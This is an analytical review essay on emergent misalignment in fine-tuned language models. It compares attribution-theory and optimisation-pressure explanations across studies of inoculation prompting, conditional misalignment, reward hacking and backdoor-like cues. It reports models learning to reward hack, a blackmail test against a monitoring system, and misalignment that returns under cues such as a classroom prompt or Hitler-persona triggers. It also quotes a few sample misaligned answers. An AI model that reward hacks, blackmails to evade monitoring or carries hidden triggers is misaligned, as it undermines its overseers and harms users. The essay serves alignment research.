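The shift in GPT-4o's ratings of Putin lasted only as long as the conversation, because the essay changed the text the model was working from but not its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Emergent misalignment is a change in the weights, and it appears in new conversations that contain none of the insecure code. Having earlier text in the context therefore can't explain emergent misalignment, even if it explains most of the shift in the Putin ratings.

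A model could also take account of choice when it reads a conversation, yet learn as much from forced behaviour as from free behaviour during fine-tuning. The earlier toy model, in which a training step follows the Bayesian inference, gives some reason to expect a connection between how a model reads behaviour and what it learns from it, but real fine-tuning can change far more than the balance between two kinds of author.

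None of the emergent-misalignment experiments described so far varied choice by itself. The educational control comes closest. A user who asks for insecure code leaves the assistant less freedom than a user who asks for ordinary code and gets insecure code anyway. But the educational user also gives an innocent reason, so the reason, the instruction or both could explain the lack of misalignment. The jailbreak control doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction either, because it used different tasks and replies. Its requests gave no innocent reason and it also produced almost no misalignment, which might suggest that an instruction is enough. A clean test would train models on identical insecure replies and change only whether the assistant could have refused.

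## Justification strength: training prompts that ask for the bad behaviour

Several teams have run a related test that keeps the training replies the same and changes the prompt before them. They add a sentence that asks for or describes the unwanted behaviour, called an inoculation prompt, and remove it before testing the model. If fine-tuning involves the kind of discounting Kelley described, the model should change less when the prompt gives a better excuse for the behaviour.

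### Spanish and capital letters

Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method with two harmless habits, writing in Spanish and writing in capital letters. They had a language model rewrite correct worked solutions to short maths problems in this style, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The fine-tuned model also used Spanish and capital letters when it answered ordinary chat requests.

They then added "You always speak in Spanish" to the system prompt (text that sets up the conversation before the user's first message) of every training example, and fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on these examples. When they tested this model without the sentence, it answered in English, often in capitals. A second model, whose training prompts mentioned capitals instead, answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals. Neither model could have copied its combination of language and capitalization from the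 data, because every training solution was in capitalized Spanish.

The method also works when the habits appear in different examples. After training on an even mix of Spanish and French solutions, GPT-4.1 answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish sentence only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

Attribution can explain this easily, since someone who speaks Spanish because they were told to hasn't shown any preference for Spanish. But optimisation pressure explains it too, because the instruction makes Spanish words more probable before training starts. Tan and colleagues prefer this second explanation, and add that models may learn habits in a general form because that is a more stable way to fit the data.

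They also tracked the training of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, by asking it questions such as what H2O is commonly called. When the training prompt mentioned Spanish, the probability of "WATER" rose quickly while that of "Agua" soon levelled off. This shows that the model was learning to write in capitals more than to answer in Spanish, but both explanations predict that.

### Four prompts on insecure code

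Tan and colleagues then compared four system prompts on the insecure-code data:

| Prompt | What it contains | Emergent misalignment without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| General | "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | Almost none |
| Specific | The model's code often has a subtle error, but it is helpful, honest and harmless outside code | Greatly reduced |
| Placebo | Users often ask the model for code, and it is helpful, honest and harmless outside code | Not prevented |
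| Trigger | A meaningless marker | Not prevented |

The models trained with the general prompt still wrote insecure code when tested without it, so they had learned the task but not the broader misalignment. The placebo also described the model as harmless outside code, so this reassurance can't explain why the specific prompt worked.

The educational requests give a reason for writing insecure code, but neither of the two effective prompts does. The specific prompt describes a quirk. An observer who already knows that a programmer makes subtle mistakes has less reason to suspect malice after another one. This can count as discounting, but the competing cause is another trait, not the situation. Bem's theory is about circumstances, and it isn't clear that a quirk is a circumstance.

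The wording of the prompt also matters in ways that are hard to explain by how good an excuse it provides. Prompts containing the word "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" had much less effect, even though the two are equally poor excuses.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested irrelevant prompts more thoroughly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on openly harmful advice, which raised its "evil" score to about 92 out of 100. Prompts made of random sentences left 97% of that effect in place, and neutral instructions left 95%. Prompts asking for flattery left 66% on average, but "evil" scores ranged from 12 to 84 depending on the prompt. Discounting does not easily explain why the best of these prompts worked so well, because a request for flattery should not excuse telling users how to manipulate people.

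Part of the benefit may still come simply from the change of prompt between training and testing. Riché and Warncke's *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) found that models can tie what they learn to the exact training prompt, and that varying its wording weakens inoculation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) likewise concludes that the behaviour becomes less common by default but can still be elicited.

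### Alice and Bob

Tan and colleagues tested whether a prompt works through its meaning or through the output the model has learned to produce after it. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on two arbitrary associations, so that it answered in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Then they fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish solutions under one of the two prompts.

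The prompt "You are Bob" reduced the spread of Spanish about as much as an explicit sentence about Spanish did. "You are Alice" had an effect on capitals in the expected direction, but it was weaker.

In another version, the first stage taught the model to speak German as Alice and Spanish as Bob. Further training on German solutions under an ordinary prompt made the model speak German even as Bob. When the German solutions came with the prompt "You are Alice", it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the Alice prompt did not have this effect. But skipping that stage also removes the training that taught the model to speak Spanish as Bob, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

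The name "Bob" makes Spanish expected without giving a reason to speak it, so the result favours optimisation pressure over an explanation based on justification. The model could be attributing the Spanish to Bob and learning nothing about its usual self, but that would fit the persona account better than Bem's theory, because it assigns the behaviour to a different character.

### Stronger elicitation, less change

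Wichers and colleagues tested whether the prompts that most strongly elicit an unwanted behaviour before training are also the best at preventing the model from learning it. For each prompt, they measured how much of the behaviour it elicited from the untrained model, then trained the model with that prompt and measured how much of the behaviour remained under a neutral prompt.

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation between elicitation and protection |
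|---|---|---|
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong solution | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurants higher if a review mentions ambience | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Writing harassing replies | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Qwen 2 7B base | None usable, because no prompt elicited it |

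The correlation was therefore at least 0.57 in four of the five cases. This helps in choosing prompts but is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it might appear. The comparisons included neutral and irrelevant instructions, which neither elicit the behaviour nor stop the model from learning it. Including them could produce a correlation even if there were no pattern among the relevant prompts. The experiments also measured whether a model learned the trained behaviour, whereas emergent misalignment is a change in other behaviour.

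There were exceptions. Requests for code that passed only the visible test protected Qwen 2 even though they had elicited no such code from it. Wichers and colleagues point out that this model had no training in following instructions. With Mixtral, a prompt that gave a single example of a test-specific solution also elicited no such code, but it worked well for inoculation. Three of the prompts about agreeing with the user elicited a lot of agreement but protected poorly.

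The wording of the agreement prompts also casts some doubt on discounting. Statements that the user's solution was correct mostly worked, but instructions to say that the user was correct worked poorly. On Bem's theory, an order to say something is nearly the strongest excuse for saying it, so these instructions should have worked well. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" also worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond", and neither theory obviously explains why.

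Wichers and colleagues express their model of the process as an equation:

trait gained under a neutral prompt = k × (level the training data reward − level the prompt elicits before training)

Here k is the share of the training effect that remains when the prompt is removed. The earlier example with levels of 0.9 and 0.85 assumed that k was 1. Estimates of k from 32 comparisons in which GPT-4.1 mini learned traits such as playfulness and brevity were usually close to 1.

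The equation makes the unusual prediction that if a prompt elicits more of a trait than the training data contain, training should leave the model with less of the trait than it had originally. A model trained on playful, brief replies while being asked for brief ones did become less brief than it had been, since the request alone had made its answers briefer than the training replies. However, an attribution theorist would expect the same result, because someone who is asked for a brief answer and gives a moderately long one seems long-winded.

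Grant and colleagues measured surprise directly, as the average penalty per token (a word or part of a word) on the harmful training text. Their "evil" prompts lowered this penalty from 3.70 to 3.36, making each token about 1.4 times as probable on average. Neutral prompts raised it slightly, to 3.83. These results support Tan and colleagues' account of why inoculation prompts work.

But lower surprise isn't necessary for protection. Grant and colleagues also steered the model's internal activity towards "evil" during training. At the strength they mainly used, this raised the penalty to 3.97, yet the model's final "evil" score was 33, compared with 32 when they used the prompts. The simple version of optimisation pressure, in which less surprising text teaches less, can't explain this result. It fits Wichers and colleagues' version better, because steering may supply more of the trait than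 the model needs to match the data, and training then reduces the trait. Discounting explains the result less well, since steering adds no excuse to the conversation.

### The "evil assistant" puzzle

"You are a malicious, evil assistant" is the hardest of these prompts for self-perception theory, because it names a disposition and gives the model no excuse for its behaviour. If the model infers its character from its behaviour, writing thousands of insecure replies under that description should confirm it and increase misalignment. But Tan and colleagues found less misalignment in GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, as the optimisation-pressure explanation predicts.

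A defender can again reply that the prompt is really an instruction to play a villain, because developers often write "You are a pirate" when they want a model to talk like one.

That reply is plausible, but it works only if a benign assistant would obey. Suppose a malicious author told to be evil writes insecure code with probability 0.95. If a benign author given the same instruction would do so with the same probability, the chance of malice stays at 0.01, as it did when the user asked for the code. If the benign author would usually refuse, and would write the code with probability only 0.05, one example of insecure code raises the chance of malice to 0.16 and two independent examples raise it to 0.78.

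Safety-trained models often refuse requests for bad behaviour. This may be why the inoculation prompts for emergent misalignment in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to elicit it before training. The best of ten rewordings, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor", elicited more. It also gives a stronger justification for the behaviour, because it explicitly asks the model to play a role.

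A defender of self-perception theory can therefore make the testable claim that the "evil assistant" prompt protects a model only if the model would have gone along with it before training. But the optimisation-pressure account predicts the same thing, because a prompt that the model refuses to follow doesn't make the training replies likely. Treating the prompt as an instruction avoids the theory's wrong prediction, but it also means that the two accounts no longer disagree here.

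The reply treats "You are evil" as a circumstance, but it is then hard to think of a system prompt that would count as information about the model's character. The defender could also have explained the opposite result easily, by saying that the model accepted the label and then saw itself live up to it. Someone willing to give either explanation should have given the observed reduction a probability of only about 0.5, so the result favours the optimisation-pressure explanation, which clearly predicts it.

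A side experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that a prompt can work without being an excuse or a request. They trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy that had been told to love owls. The trained model named the owl its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. A training prompt telling the model that it hated owls prevented this increase, but one about loving birds didn't. Tan and colleagues suspect that the word "owl" itself matters. The "malicious" and "evil" prompts may differ in effect for a similarly shallow reason.

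### Permission and prohibition in reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model may learn to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to reward hack became broadly misaligned. They also found that a system prompt presenting the hacks as acceptable prevented the misalignment, even though the models still hacked.

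Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it usually had to cheat to pass. Every system prompt described two ways to cheat, including stopping the program before the tests ran. One permission prompt added that the model's task was just to make the grading script pass. The other asked it to hack whenever possible, explained that this would help the developers find weaknesses, and called hacking "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

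The five runs that learned to hack without permission ended with misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that had permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Even without permission, though, learning to hack had a fairly small effect. When Jose and Stastny left out one test, in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, learning to hack raised the average score only from 0.265 to 0.298.

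Another replication, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, did not find the benefit. Average misalignment was highest with the prompt that asked for hacking. In a discussion of the results, they agreed that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

The evidence on prohibition is also mixed. Kelley's augmentation principle suggests that hacking despite a prohibition should reveal more about the model's character than hacking with permission. Consistent with this, *How Hard Is It to Inoculate Against Misalignment Generalization?* (Jose, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues increased broader misalignment in reinforcement learning by presenting the acts as more misaligned. Jose could not reproduce this effect in supervised fine-tuning.

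The optimisation-pressure account also predicts augmentation, because a prohibition makes the bad reply more surprising. The failed prediction therefore counts somewhat against both accounts, although a ceiling effect could explain it. In the earlier calculation, two unrequested insecure replies already raised the probability of malice to 0.96, so a prohibition could add little after thousands of examples.

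Jose and Stastny's main experiment is a more direct test of justification. They first trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents, instead of giving permission in the prompt. The documents presented reward hacking as a helpful way for AI systems to expose flaws in their tests. Afterwards, the model defended this view in arguments and judged its own hacks more favourably. If it saw nothing wrong with hacking, it should not have inferred anything bad about its character from learning to hack.

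But the model with the documents became more misaligned than the models without them. Its scores after learning to hack ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. The documents caused some misalignment before the model learned to hack, mostly on the blackmail test. Excluding that test, learning to hack raised the score by 0.134, about four times the increase in the ordinary model.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the new belief was shallow and that the documents may have strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment. A defender of self-perception theory could then say that the model never really accepted the excuse. But the model passed eleven different tests of the belief, so the defender would need another test that could have revealed the problem before training. The result is also hard to explain by optimisation pressure, because the documents made the model start hacking sooner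 and more reliably, which should have made the hacks less surprising.

### Two dose-response curves

Self-perception theory predicts less change when the excuse for the bad behaviour is stronger, while the optimisation-pressure explanation predicts less change when the prompt elicits the behaviour more strongly. A clearer request for bad behaviour usually strengthens both the excuse and the elicitation, so the two explanations are easy to confuse.

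In the two-author calculation, how strongly a prompt elicits insecure code and how well it excuses that code are almost the same number. When nearly all authors are benign, the chance that a prompt elicits insecure code is close to the chance that a benign author would write it on request, and this second chance also determines how well the request excuses the code.

The predicted curves still have different shapes. Suppose a prompt excuses the code almost completely, so that each reply is only 1.01 times as probable from a malicious author as from a benign one. Then 6,000 independent replies would multiply the odds of malice by 1.01^6000, which is more than 10^25. Taken literally, discounting therefore predicts full misalignment unless the excuse is perfect, whereas Wichers and colleagues' equation predicts a gradual decline. Partial protection is common in the experiments, which rules out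 the literal version of discounting. But few people would defend that version, because fine-tuning doesn't treat every example as independent evidence.

The cases where excuse and elicitation come apart are more useful, but they don't all favour the same account:

| Training condition | Does it excuse the behaviour? | Does it elicit the behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Bob", after Bob has learned Spanish | No | Yes | Spanish spreads less |
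| Asking Qwen 2 base for code that passes only the visible test | Yes | No | Less such code |
| Showing Mixtral one test-specific solution | Hardly | No | Less such code |
| Documents defending reward hacking | Yes | Yes, hacking starts sooner | More misalignment |

The Bob result supports elicitation, while the Qwen 2 result supports excuses. A defender of optimisation pressure could answer that a prompt may make the training replies more probable, but not probable enough to appear in a test. This may also explain the Mixtral result. The penalty on the training replies would show whether this is right, and would be a better measure of elicitation than how often the behaviour appears.

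The data can therefore separate relevant prompts from irrelevant ones, and they show that how strongly a prompt elicits the bad behaviour predicts fairly well how much it will protect. They can't show that excusing the behaviour has an effect of its own, because none of these studies measured how well a prompt excuses the behaviour separately from how strongly it elicits it.

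## Misalignment that returns when the training context returns

If an excuse stops a model from learning anything bad about its character, the model should behave well whatever a later conversation looks like. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by reformatting the usual test questions to resemble the training data. Some models that had seemed well-behaved then gave misaligned answers. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, which appears only when the prompt contains cues from the training context.

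### The classroom prompt

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned seven GPT-4.1 models, each with a different random seed, on the original educational dataset, in which users ask for insecure code for innocent reasons. They trained seven more on secure code as controls. They then asked every model each of the eight standard questions 100 times, first on their own and then inside a classroom prompt. In this prompt, the user is preparing materials for a class, marks where the answer goes with "COMPLETE ANSWER HERE", and adds a note that the answer "does not intentionally contain errors" and is for legitimate purposes only.

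The educational models gave almost no misaligned answers without the classroom prompt, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when it was included. One answer said that women belong in the kitchen. The secure-code models gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the prompt, so the prompt doesn't produce such answers by itself. For six GPT-4o models trained on the educational data, the rate was only 0.3%.

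The 7.1% averages questions with very different results. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three seeds, the rate was 8.0%. If each question counts equally, nearly all of that came from three questions, about gender roles (30.4% misaligned), the model's one wish (16.5%) and what it would do as ruler of the world (14.4%). A further repeat gave 7.3%. The effect is therefore repeatable but small in GPT-4.1, and it is practically absent in GPT-4o, the model that produced the original contrast. The effect also depended on who had written the training replies.

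### The problem for attribution

In the two-author calculation, a request that both authors would fulfil leaves the probability of malice at 0.01, however many examples the model sees. By that reasoning, the educational models learned nothing about malice because the request excused the examples, so a classroom prompt should not reveal any malice.

A defender of self-perception theory could object that the classroom prompt restores the training setting but withdraws the excuse. In training, the user wrote that the code would intentionally contain vulnerabilities, whereas in the test, the user writes that the answer contains no intentional errors. This is a fair objection to the idea that the excuse itself triggers the misalignment, but it doesn't explain where the misalignment came from.

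Another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments avoids the objection, because the training prompt gave the model an innocent reason for its wrong answers and the researchers tested it with exactly the same prompt. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on a different model's wrong answers to trivia questions. The system prompt told it to get trivia wrong on purpose, "as if playing a game", and to answer everything else accurately and helpfully. When tested with that prompt, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 18.4% of the time, although none of these is a trivia question. The original DeepSeek model gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

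Models trained without an excuse complicate the picture. In a related set of runs, DeepSeek models that had learned wrong trivia answers without the game prompt were misaligned 17.9% to 24.9% of the time when the researchers added it at test. The classroom prompt also affected GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that nobody had asked for:

| GPT-4.1 trained on | Plain questions | Classroom prompt |
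|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, no excuse (first repeat) | 57.7% | 64.1% |
| Insecure code, educational excuse (first repeat) | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Insecure code, no excuse (second repeat) | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| Insecure code, educational excuse (second repeat) | 0.6% | 7.3% |

The classroom prompt added six to eight percentage points in every row, including those for models trained without the excuse. It may therefore work partly because it looks like a fill-in-the-blank coding task, rather than because it mentions a class.

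The right-hand column also contains the best evidence for attribution in these experiments. The excuse removed more than four fifths of the misalignment even when the prompt resembled the training context. If the excuse had only hidden the misalignment behind a cue, bringing back the cue should have restored most of it. A closer copy of the training prompts might restore more, but an exact copy would ask for a deliberately bad answer, so a bad answer would be hard to interpret. The optimisation-pressure account can also explain the reduction.

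### Prompts with the opposite meaning

Inoculation prompts reduce misalignment on standard questions, but here too, other system prompts can bring some of it back. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then replaced it with other system prompts. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back some misaligned answers, and a prompt that encouraged political incorrectness brought back more. The highest rate of misaligned answers the researchers report for these models is 31%. The innocent prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models fine-tuned on secure code. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that even "You write secure code" could bring misalignment back in an inoculated model.

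A second experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 in which the assistant answers personal questions as Adolf Hitler might have, for instance by naming Wagner as its favourite composer. GPT-4.1 trained on this data called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name with the formatting instruction used in the 90 examples. Adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly prevented this. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten inoculated models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. The researchers dropped one model in which inoculation had failed.

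With the inoculation prompt restored, the remaining models called themselves Hitler almost every time. They also did so at substantial rates when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If the models had attributed the persona to being told to play one, telling them not to should have prevented it.

But the models varied widely. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. The same prompt raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so inoculation can't fully explain the prompt's effect. The effect on broader behaviour was modest. On the eight standard questions, the inoculated models were misaligned 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt. Models trained without inoculation were misaligned 11% of the time without a system prompt.

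A different inoculation prompt gave nearly the reverse result. It asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" from this prompt at test time stopped the model from answering as Hitler, while a paraphrase in quite different words made it do so again. The trigger depended more on the prompt's meaning than on its wording. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two prompts as examples of what can happen, not as evidence of a reliable pattern.

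### A disposition that belongs to a situation

A defender of self-perception theory can best reply that the model inferred a disposition limited to one kind of situation. Someone can conclude that they are ruthless at chess without concluding that they are ruthless in general. Bem's first postulate allows this, because it refers to circumstances as well as behaviour.

The two-author calculation can also cover three types of author: benign, malicious everywhere, and malicious only when a request involves a class. If the request excuses the code completely, training favours none of them. If the excuse is slightly imperfect, training favours both malicious types equally over the benign one, because every training request gives a class as the innocent purpose and so can't distinguish between the two.

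The starting probabilities of general malice and classroom malice then decide the outcome. If these are 0.0001 and 0.001, classroom malice stays ten times as probable as general malice throughout training. With overwhelming evidence, the probabilities approach 0.09 and 0.91. The reply therefore works if earlier safety training made general malice much less likely than classroom malice. That is plausible, since safety training presumably includes far more ordinary chat than requests for insecure code, but a defender would need to show it independently.

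It is harder for self-perception theory to explain which disposition the model infers. A person who had written insecure code for several teachers might conclude that they do what teachers ask, but would be unlikely to conclude that they become sexist when somebody mentions a class. Dubiński and colleagues stress that once a cue triggers conditional misalignment, it is broad and includes harmful advice and extreme views as well as the trained behaviour.

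Misalignment can also become conditional without any excuse. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time. Adding a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string raised this to 25.0%. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. That model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

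Nadaf saw a related pattern after editing a fine-tuned model's weights to suppress its misalignment. An inoculation-style prompt raised the model's measured leaning towards misaligned answers back above Nadaf's threshold for the onset of misalignment, though Nadaf tried this at only one setting.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the training replies more probable both by shifting the model's overall tendencies and by teaching it tendencies specific to features of the prompt, such as code templates or a mention of a class. Excuses and helpful chat data reduce the overall shift more than the prompt-specific tendencies. This explanation covers models with and without an excuse and doesn't require the model to infer anything about itself.

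A defender of self-perception theory can still apply it to a tendency that appears in certain situations, but the theory then adds only the claim that the model acquired the tendency by observing its own behaviour, which none of these experiments tests. The persona account fits the results more easily, since different prompts can draw out different characters, but it didn't predict which prompts would do so.

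### An invented token

It is hard to separate a prompt's meaning from its role as a cue when the model already knows what the words mean. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to control the meaning by inventing a token. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family on documents that used the token as the name of a special mode. In these documents, AI systems behave unsafely in the special mode, for research purposes, and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in the special mode, and tested it without that prompt.

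The model gave bad advice 21% of the time on new advice questions and was misaligned 17% of the time on broader tests. For a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents, the rates were 49% and 41%, so the meaning the documents gave to the token reduced both rates. But documents in which the special mode only made the AI talk about baking also lowered the broader rate, to 22%. Discounting has a hard time explaining this result, because a tendency to talk about baking doesn't excuse dangerous medical advice.

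The model evidently responded to more than the invented token. When the system prompt instead used ordinary English to place the model "in quarantine mode", the rates rose to 51% on advice questions and 37% on broader tests. "Sandbox" and "simulation" had smaller effects. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the same prompts had produced rates of 0% and 2%. The model may have been responding to related meanings, but all of these prompts also share the "in … mode" pattern with some of the training prompts, and the researchers didn't report a test with an unrelated word in that position.

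The models most clearly failed to follow the token's meaning when it was negated. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, then told them in a system prompt that the assistant was not in the special mode. One of three runs was misaligned on both sets of test questions. Another still gave risky advice but was less misaligned on the standard questions, and the third was less misaligned on both, though no run behaved well throughout. The researchers conclude that the boundary depends more on the token's presence than on its meaning in context. The three runs show that the models don't reliably understand the negation, but they are too few and too varied to measure how much the token matters.

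### Disclaimers that models partly ignore

This resembles negation neglect, in which a model trained on a claim together with a statement that the claim is false often comes to believe the claim (Mayne et al., *Negation Neglect*, 2026). In an experiment closer to inoculation, Mayne and colleagues trained models on misaligned conversations with a disclaimer that an assistant should not behave this way. The disclaimer reduced misalignment, but the models were still more misaligned than models trained on good conversations.

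A competent reader who saw thousands of conversations labelled as bad examples would not conclude that the assistant should be malicious or usually is. The partial reduction suggests that the disclaimer's meaning had some effect, but less than it would have on such a reader. The form of the negation also matters. Training on "X isn't Y" avoids most of the problem that arises with "the following is false: X is Y", although both give a reader the same information.

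This is a difficulty for any account in which fine-tuning moves a model toward the conclusions its training text supports, including the Bayesian version of the persona account. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and higher with 1.8 billion. They suggest that negation neglect may also explain this increase. With more documents, the examples of bad behaviour may have become more prominent than the statements that limited it to the special mode.

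### Predicting which prompts bring the behaviour back

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* compares two ways of predicting whether a prompt will trigger misalignment. The experiment used two Qwen models trained on five kinds of harmful advice under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The smaller model was misaligned 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. For each of the 18 system prompts tested, the researchers measured how close the model's internal state just before answering was to its average state on the training examples.

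This internal similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. For the similarity between the two prompts' texts, as judged by a separate language model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. When the trained habit was writing in capitals, the correlation was about 0.9 in both models for internal similarity and slightly negative for text similarity.

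The result suggests that the model's own grouping of prompts matters more than how similar they look to another model. It doesn't show that cues matter more than meaning, because a model's internal state can represent meaning as well as wording. The result is also only a correlation. A model may be in a state close to the training state whenever it is about to give a bad answer, whatever the cause.

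*Inoculation Adapters* gives more direct evidence by replacing the inoculation prompt with a temporary set of weights that supplies the bad behaviour during training. The basic version left fewer and much weaker accidental triggers than prompts did, perhaps because the conversation contained no special wording for the model to associate with the behaviour.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, kept the inoculation prompt but also trained on clean examples with varied prompts that didn't request the bad behaviour, including negations of the inoculation prompt. The clean examples were 5% of the data, repeated until they filled a quarter of training. In all six setups, the bad behaviour leaked less into other prompts than with ordinary inoculation. Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the benefit didn't come only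 from seeing more good behaviour.

Attribution theory could explain this result through another of Kelley's proposals, the covariation principle, by which people attribute behaviour to whatever it varies with. If every training example contains the request, the model gets no evidence of what happens without it, and has little basis for treating the request as the cause. But examples without the request would help any learner that picks up on differences between contexts, whether or not it was explaining anybody's behaviour.

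The evidence favours an explanation in which training prompts work partly through their meaning and partly as cues. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, a meaningless marker didn't prevent misalignment, whereas an educational reason prevented most of it, even under the classroom prompt. The 7% or 8% that remained in GPT-4.1 is too small to show that the excuse failed, but complete discounting predicts almost none. Discounting also doesn't explain why misalignment returns under a prompt that forbids the trained behaviour. Defenders of self-perception theory can keep discounting as a partial effect, but they need another process, such as learned association, to explain which prompts bring back the remaining misalignment.

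## Salience of harmful intent: harmful, careless and merely odd training data

The inoculation experiments changed the prompt but kept the same bad replies. Another way to test whether models infer a character is to change the replies. If two datasets contain equally harmful advice, but the advice looks deliberate in one and accidental in the other, self-perception theory predicts that the deliberate-looking advice will cause more broad misalignment.

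Suppose every author is either careless or malicious, and careless authors are ten times as common. If both kinds are equally likely to write a particular dangerous answer, the chance that its author is malicious stays at 1 in 11. If the answer gloats about the harm, so that a malicious author is 100 times as likely as a careless one to write it, the chance rises to 10 in 11.

The persona account makes the same prediction for the same reason. Only self-perception theory also predicts that visible intent will matter more when the model wrote the answers itself. Existing studies of intent haven't tested that, but they do provide evidence on whether intent matters at all.

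### Evil numbers

Betley and colleagues built a dataset with no harmful content. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers, then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often in the dataset.

The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers most often when the researchers wrapped the test questions in text like that of the training examples. GPT-4o models trained on numbers from an ordinary or explicitly helpful assistant showed almost no misalignment in any question format.

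Continuing a sequence with 666 hurts nobody, so these models can't have become misaligned by learning to do harm. A reader might suspect that someone who keeps writing 666 is trying to be sinister. But a model can also pick up a trait from numbers that show no visible sign of it, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment with the owl-loving model. The control numbers lacked both the sinister associations and any hidden trace of the evil instruction, so comparing the two sets can't establish which one mattered. Inserting 666 by hand into ordinary sequences would be a better test.

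### Bad advice that could be an honest mistake

Bad advice is harmful, but its intent is often unclear. In one example from Betley and colleagues, a parent says a child has swallowed a cleaning product, and the assistant recommends vinegar. In another, the assistant tells a kayaker that a helmet and life jacket aren't strictly necessary in rapids. Either answer could come from someone malicious or someone overconfident.

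Training data need not be openly malicious to cause a lot of misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. These figures don't show whether open malice would have made the misalignment worse.

Wrong answers written by people are perhaps the closest thing to training data made of honest mistakes. Betley and colleagues mention that Wang and colleagues trained on such answers and also found broad misalignment, but the misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherence. That makes it hard to tell whether a model has a bad character or has become worse at answering.

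The earlier finding that subtly bad advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously bad advice is also weak evidence about the intent explanation, which could account for either result. Subtle errors may seem intentional because they look like sabotage, but obvious errors may also seem intentional because nobody would give such terrible advice by accident.

### An evil character against wrong advice

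Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, made the harmful intent obvious. They took questions about health, careers and car maintenance from Wang and colleagues and had GPT-5 answer them as an evil assistant that enjoys causing suffering. When asked about ankle pain after cold showers, the assistant listed some plausible causes, said it hoped the pain would become chronic and recommended letting it "fester and worsen".

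The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers and compared them with models trained on Wang and colleagues' wrong advice. The evil answers caused much more misalignment than the wrong advice, which caused a "near-zero" amount.

An intent explanation predicts this result, but the scoring also favours it. The judge model was instructed to look for clear signs of intent to harm and to exclude answers that were merely wrong, so a model that had learned to give poor advice on every subject could still score close to zero. Another team used a judge that rated how well answers matched human values, and found misalignment rates above 40% in a different model trained on wrong advice from the same source. That team's questions included medical emergencies, where bad advice is itself a misaligned answer.

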